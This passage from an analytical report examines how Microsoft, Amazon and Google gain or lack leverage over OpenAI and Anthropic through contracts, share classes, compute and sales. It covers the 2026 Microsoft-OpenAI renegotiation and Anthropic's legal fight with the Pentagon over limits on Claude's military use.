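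Microsoft used its veto to get a large stake in OpenAI and a promise of $250 billion in business. In return, OpenAI got the corporate structure it wanted and the freedom to rent computing from any provider. Six days after the deal closed, it used that freedom to sign its $38 billion contract with Amazon.

### The quarrel over Amazon's deal

Microsoft still had the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through Azure for use in other companies' software. In February 2026, alongside Amazon's $50 billion investment, Amazon and OpenAI agreed that AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that build and run AI agents. OpenAI also expanded its existing AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years, according to index.vn.

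OpenAI wanted to sell to companies that already kept their data and software on Amazon's cloud. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April memo that the partnership with Microsoft limited its ability to do so. Microsoft wanted customers to keep coming to Azure for OpenAI's models. In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI over their $50 billion cloud deal. According to *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (Tanna, 2026), Microsoft's executives believed the plan broke the spirit of their agreement with OpenAI, if not the letter. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We will sue them if they breach it."

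According to TechSpot, the disagreement was over a product called the Stateful Runtime Environment. Stateful software keeps a record of what it has done. An agent needs such a record to work on a long task, whereas an ordinary request to a model starts afresh. Amazon and OpenAI could presumably argue that they were selling a new service for running agents, which Microsoft's exclusive rights did not cover. Microsoft could answer that customers would still be using OpenAI's models through Amazon. In a joint statement that February, Microsoft and OpenAI had said that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for the models, but also that Microsoft was "excited to see" what OpenAI and Amazon would build.

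No court had to choose between these readings. BTW Media found no sign that Microsoft had filed a lawsuit, and on 27 April, less than six weeks after the reported threat, Microsoft and OpenAI changed the contract. The new terms, set out in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026), let OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud and made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive.

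OpenAI and Amazon got what they most wanted, but Microsoft got concessions in return. New OpenAI products go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot or will not support them. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, so it can apparently keep the proceeds from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. OpenAI must keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a cap, even if it achieves AGI before then. Microsoft's shares fell about 3 per cent on the news while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Investors seem to have thought Microsoft lost more than it gained, though share prices move for many reasons in a day.

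Microsoft's threat to sue was probably less convincing because it owned roughly a quarter of OpenAI and would have borne that share of any damage a lawsuit did to the company's value. OpenAI was also in a far stronger bargaining position than in 2019. It had Amazon's money and a choice of suppliers, and it was by far Microsoft's largest AI customer.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its founders designed its share structure to keep investors from gaining control. Anthropic describes five classes of shares in its prospectus.

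| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the ordinary vote | None |
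| E | Other employees | Limited matters only | None |

The trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic, choose a majority of its board. Shareholders elect the remaining directors and decide most other questions by ordinary vote. The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent of that vote, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders if they vote together.

Amazon and Google would together own about 28 per cent of Anthropic after the public offering, according to estimates that EconoTimes took from a late version of the prospectus. They have almost no voting power. Amazon could raise its stake by converting the rest of its notes, but Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) explains that its shares would gain votes only once it sold them. The buyers would then share the 49.9 per cent of the votes that the founders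 do not control. Amazon and Google can therefore sell their shares at a profit but cannot use them to direct Anthropic.

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it will gain control only when enough of the founders have left. Rijo notes that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei, one of the founders, the right to vote their shares, and that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor.

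Neither Amazon nor Google is known to hold a veto over Anthropic comparable to Microsoft's over OpenAI, although Anthropic redacted large parts of its agreements with both companies. Anthropic is well protected on paper, as was OpenAI's non-profit board in November 2023, which answered to no shareholder. Share classes would not stop a cloud company from offering jobs to Anthropic's researchers in a similar crisis.

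### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). It was the first leading lab to work with classified information, through a supply deal with Amazon. Anthropic and the department then fell out over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, but the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

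On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. In early March the Pentagon formally named the company a supply-chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The designation barred the department's staff and contractors from using Claude in its work. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) describes the step as unprecedented against an American company.

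Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to go much further and stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that he had no such authority outside defence contracts. This was vital to Anthropic because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the US government. If all three had cut ties, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power and the nearly half of its sales that came through their marketplaces.

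The cloud companies had a reason to press Anthropic to give in, because they wanted to keep selling Claude but also had defence business to protect. Amodei discussed the problem with Amazon's Andy Jassy, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Investors repeated their support while urging him to find a settlement. Some were annoyed that he had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the talks called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Reuters does not name the critics, so it is unclear whether Amazon was among them. Some investors also accepted that he could no longer back down without alienating employees and customers who admired his position.

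Once the designation was official, all three cloud companies interpreted it narrowly. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the department, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Google said it understood that it could still work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, according to *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026). *Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others* (Lamba, 2026) reports that Amazon said the same and within days was helping customers move their defence work to other models on its cloud. This meant that Amazon could keep the customers that Anthropic lost.

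Microsoft owned much less of Anthropic than Amazon or Google did, but it supported the company most openly. On 10 March it asked the federal court in San Francisco to suspend the designation for existing contracts while the judge considered Anthropic's case. In its brief, Microsoft (2026) argued largely from its own position as a contractor. The department had allowed itself six months to replace Claude but gave its suppliers no time, so Microsoft would have to review and rebuild products at once. Microsoft left most of the legal argument to Anthropic and called for a negotiated settlement.

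Microsoft also wrote that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or let autonomous machines start a war. This position is similar to Anthropic's but weaker. Anthropic's rule would prohibit a weapon that picks its own targets in a war that humans started, but Microsoft's, as written, would not.

*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief for Anthropic as individuals. TechNet and three other trade associations also filed a brief for Anthropic, in the appeals court in Washington. One of those three, whose members include Amazon and OpenAI, had already written a letter of concern that did not name Anthropic. A company may well prefer to support a partner through its trade association if it wants to avoid annoying a large customer.

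The department had used two separate laws, and the courts reached different conclusions. In August the San Francisco judge ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the department had enough grounds to consider Claude's place in its systems a security risk. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

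The department succeeded in keeping Claude out of military work, and Anthropic kept its two restrictions. Anthropic lost little by refusing. Its annualized sales rose from about $19 billion in early March to more than three times that by the third quarter.

Anthropic defied the US government, and its backers did not force it to give in. This is evidence of independence, but the test was fairly mild, because the cloud companies could obey the department and keep selling Claude to everyone else. If Hegseth had enforced his broader threat, each would have had to choose between Anthropic and its own defence contracts.

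### Whether several backers make a lab freer

OpenAI won looser terms from Microsoft as it found other suppliers and investors, which fits the idea that having several backers makes a lab freer. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in early 2026 that the company had relied on one compute provider three years earlier and that having several gave it "resilience". But OpenAI also grew enormously in those years, to more than $20 billion in annual revenue, and a company of that size could probably have won better terms from Microsoft even without other backers.

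Having three backers protected Anthropic from government pressure little better than having one would have. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sold to the same department, so all three withdrew Claude from its work. Having several suppliers protects a lab from a dispute with one of them or delays at one, but not from pressure on all of them. The three backers may still have helped Anthropic keep selling to its other customers. If Amazon had dropped Claude altogether, those customers could have bought it from Google or Microsoft, so Amazon would have lost business by being too cautious.

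Minimum-spend commitments also limit a lab's ability to make suppliers compete for its business. Suppose a lab has promised to spend 30 a year with each of three suppliers, or 90 in total. If it needs computing worth 150, all three have a reason to bid for the remaining 60. If it needs 95, it has only 5 to bargain with. If it needs 80, it has nothing to bargain with and pays 10 for machines it does not use.

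Anthropic's needs were growing quickly in 2026, so it had plenty of new business to offer suppliers. But compute was scarce, and a supplier that can easily find another customer has no need to improve its terms. Suppliers would be more willing to do so in a glut, but by then Anthropic might have little to spend beyond the minimum commitments that Sean reported. Its own customers have made few such commitments, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most can leave when they like.

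Anthropic says in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Its payments to Google help to pay for data centres that Google also needs for Gemini, but in a shortage Gemini's developers cannot use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic. Google could give priority to either Anthropic or Gemini's developers, and Microsoft gave OpenAI priority over its own AI teams.

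The conflict is sharper for OpenAI in one respect. Through 2032, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models in products that compete with OpenAI's, such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant, while it builds its own models to replace them. OpenAI cannot end that arrangement by switching to another cloud provider.

A cloud company without a vote can still influence Anthropic in other ways.

| Means of influence | What a cloud backer could do | What discourages it |
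|---|---|---|
| Votes | Very little | The founders and the trust control the board |
| Compute | Deliver late, or offer worse terms when a contract ends | Signed contracts, and other suppliers |
| Sales | Promote its in-house model or stop offering Claude | Customers who want Claude can use another cloud |
| Cash | Defer money if Anthropic misses a target | Anthropic has other investors and large reserves |

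Cash was the cloud companies' strongest source of leverage over Anthropic in 2023, but after Anthropic's public offering it was the second weakest, ahead of only votes. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces are harder to replace quickly than cash, but a cloud company that dropped Claude would send customers to its rivals.

Compute gives the cloud companies their strongest hold over the labs, because even a lab with enough money cannot buy a data centre that hasn't been built. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic intends to build its own data centres. That would end its dependence on some of its cloud providers, but only after its existing contracts with them expire.
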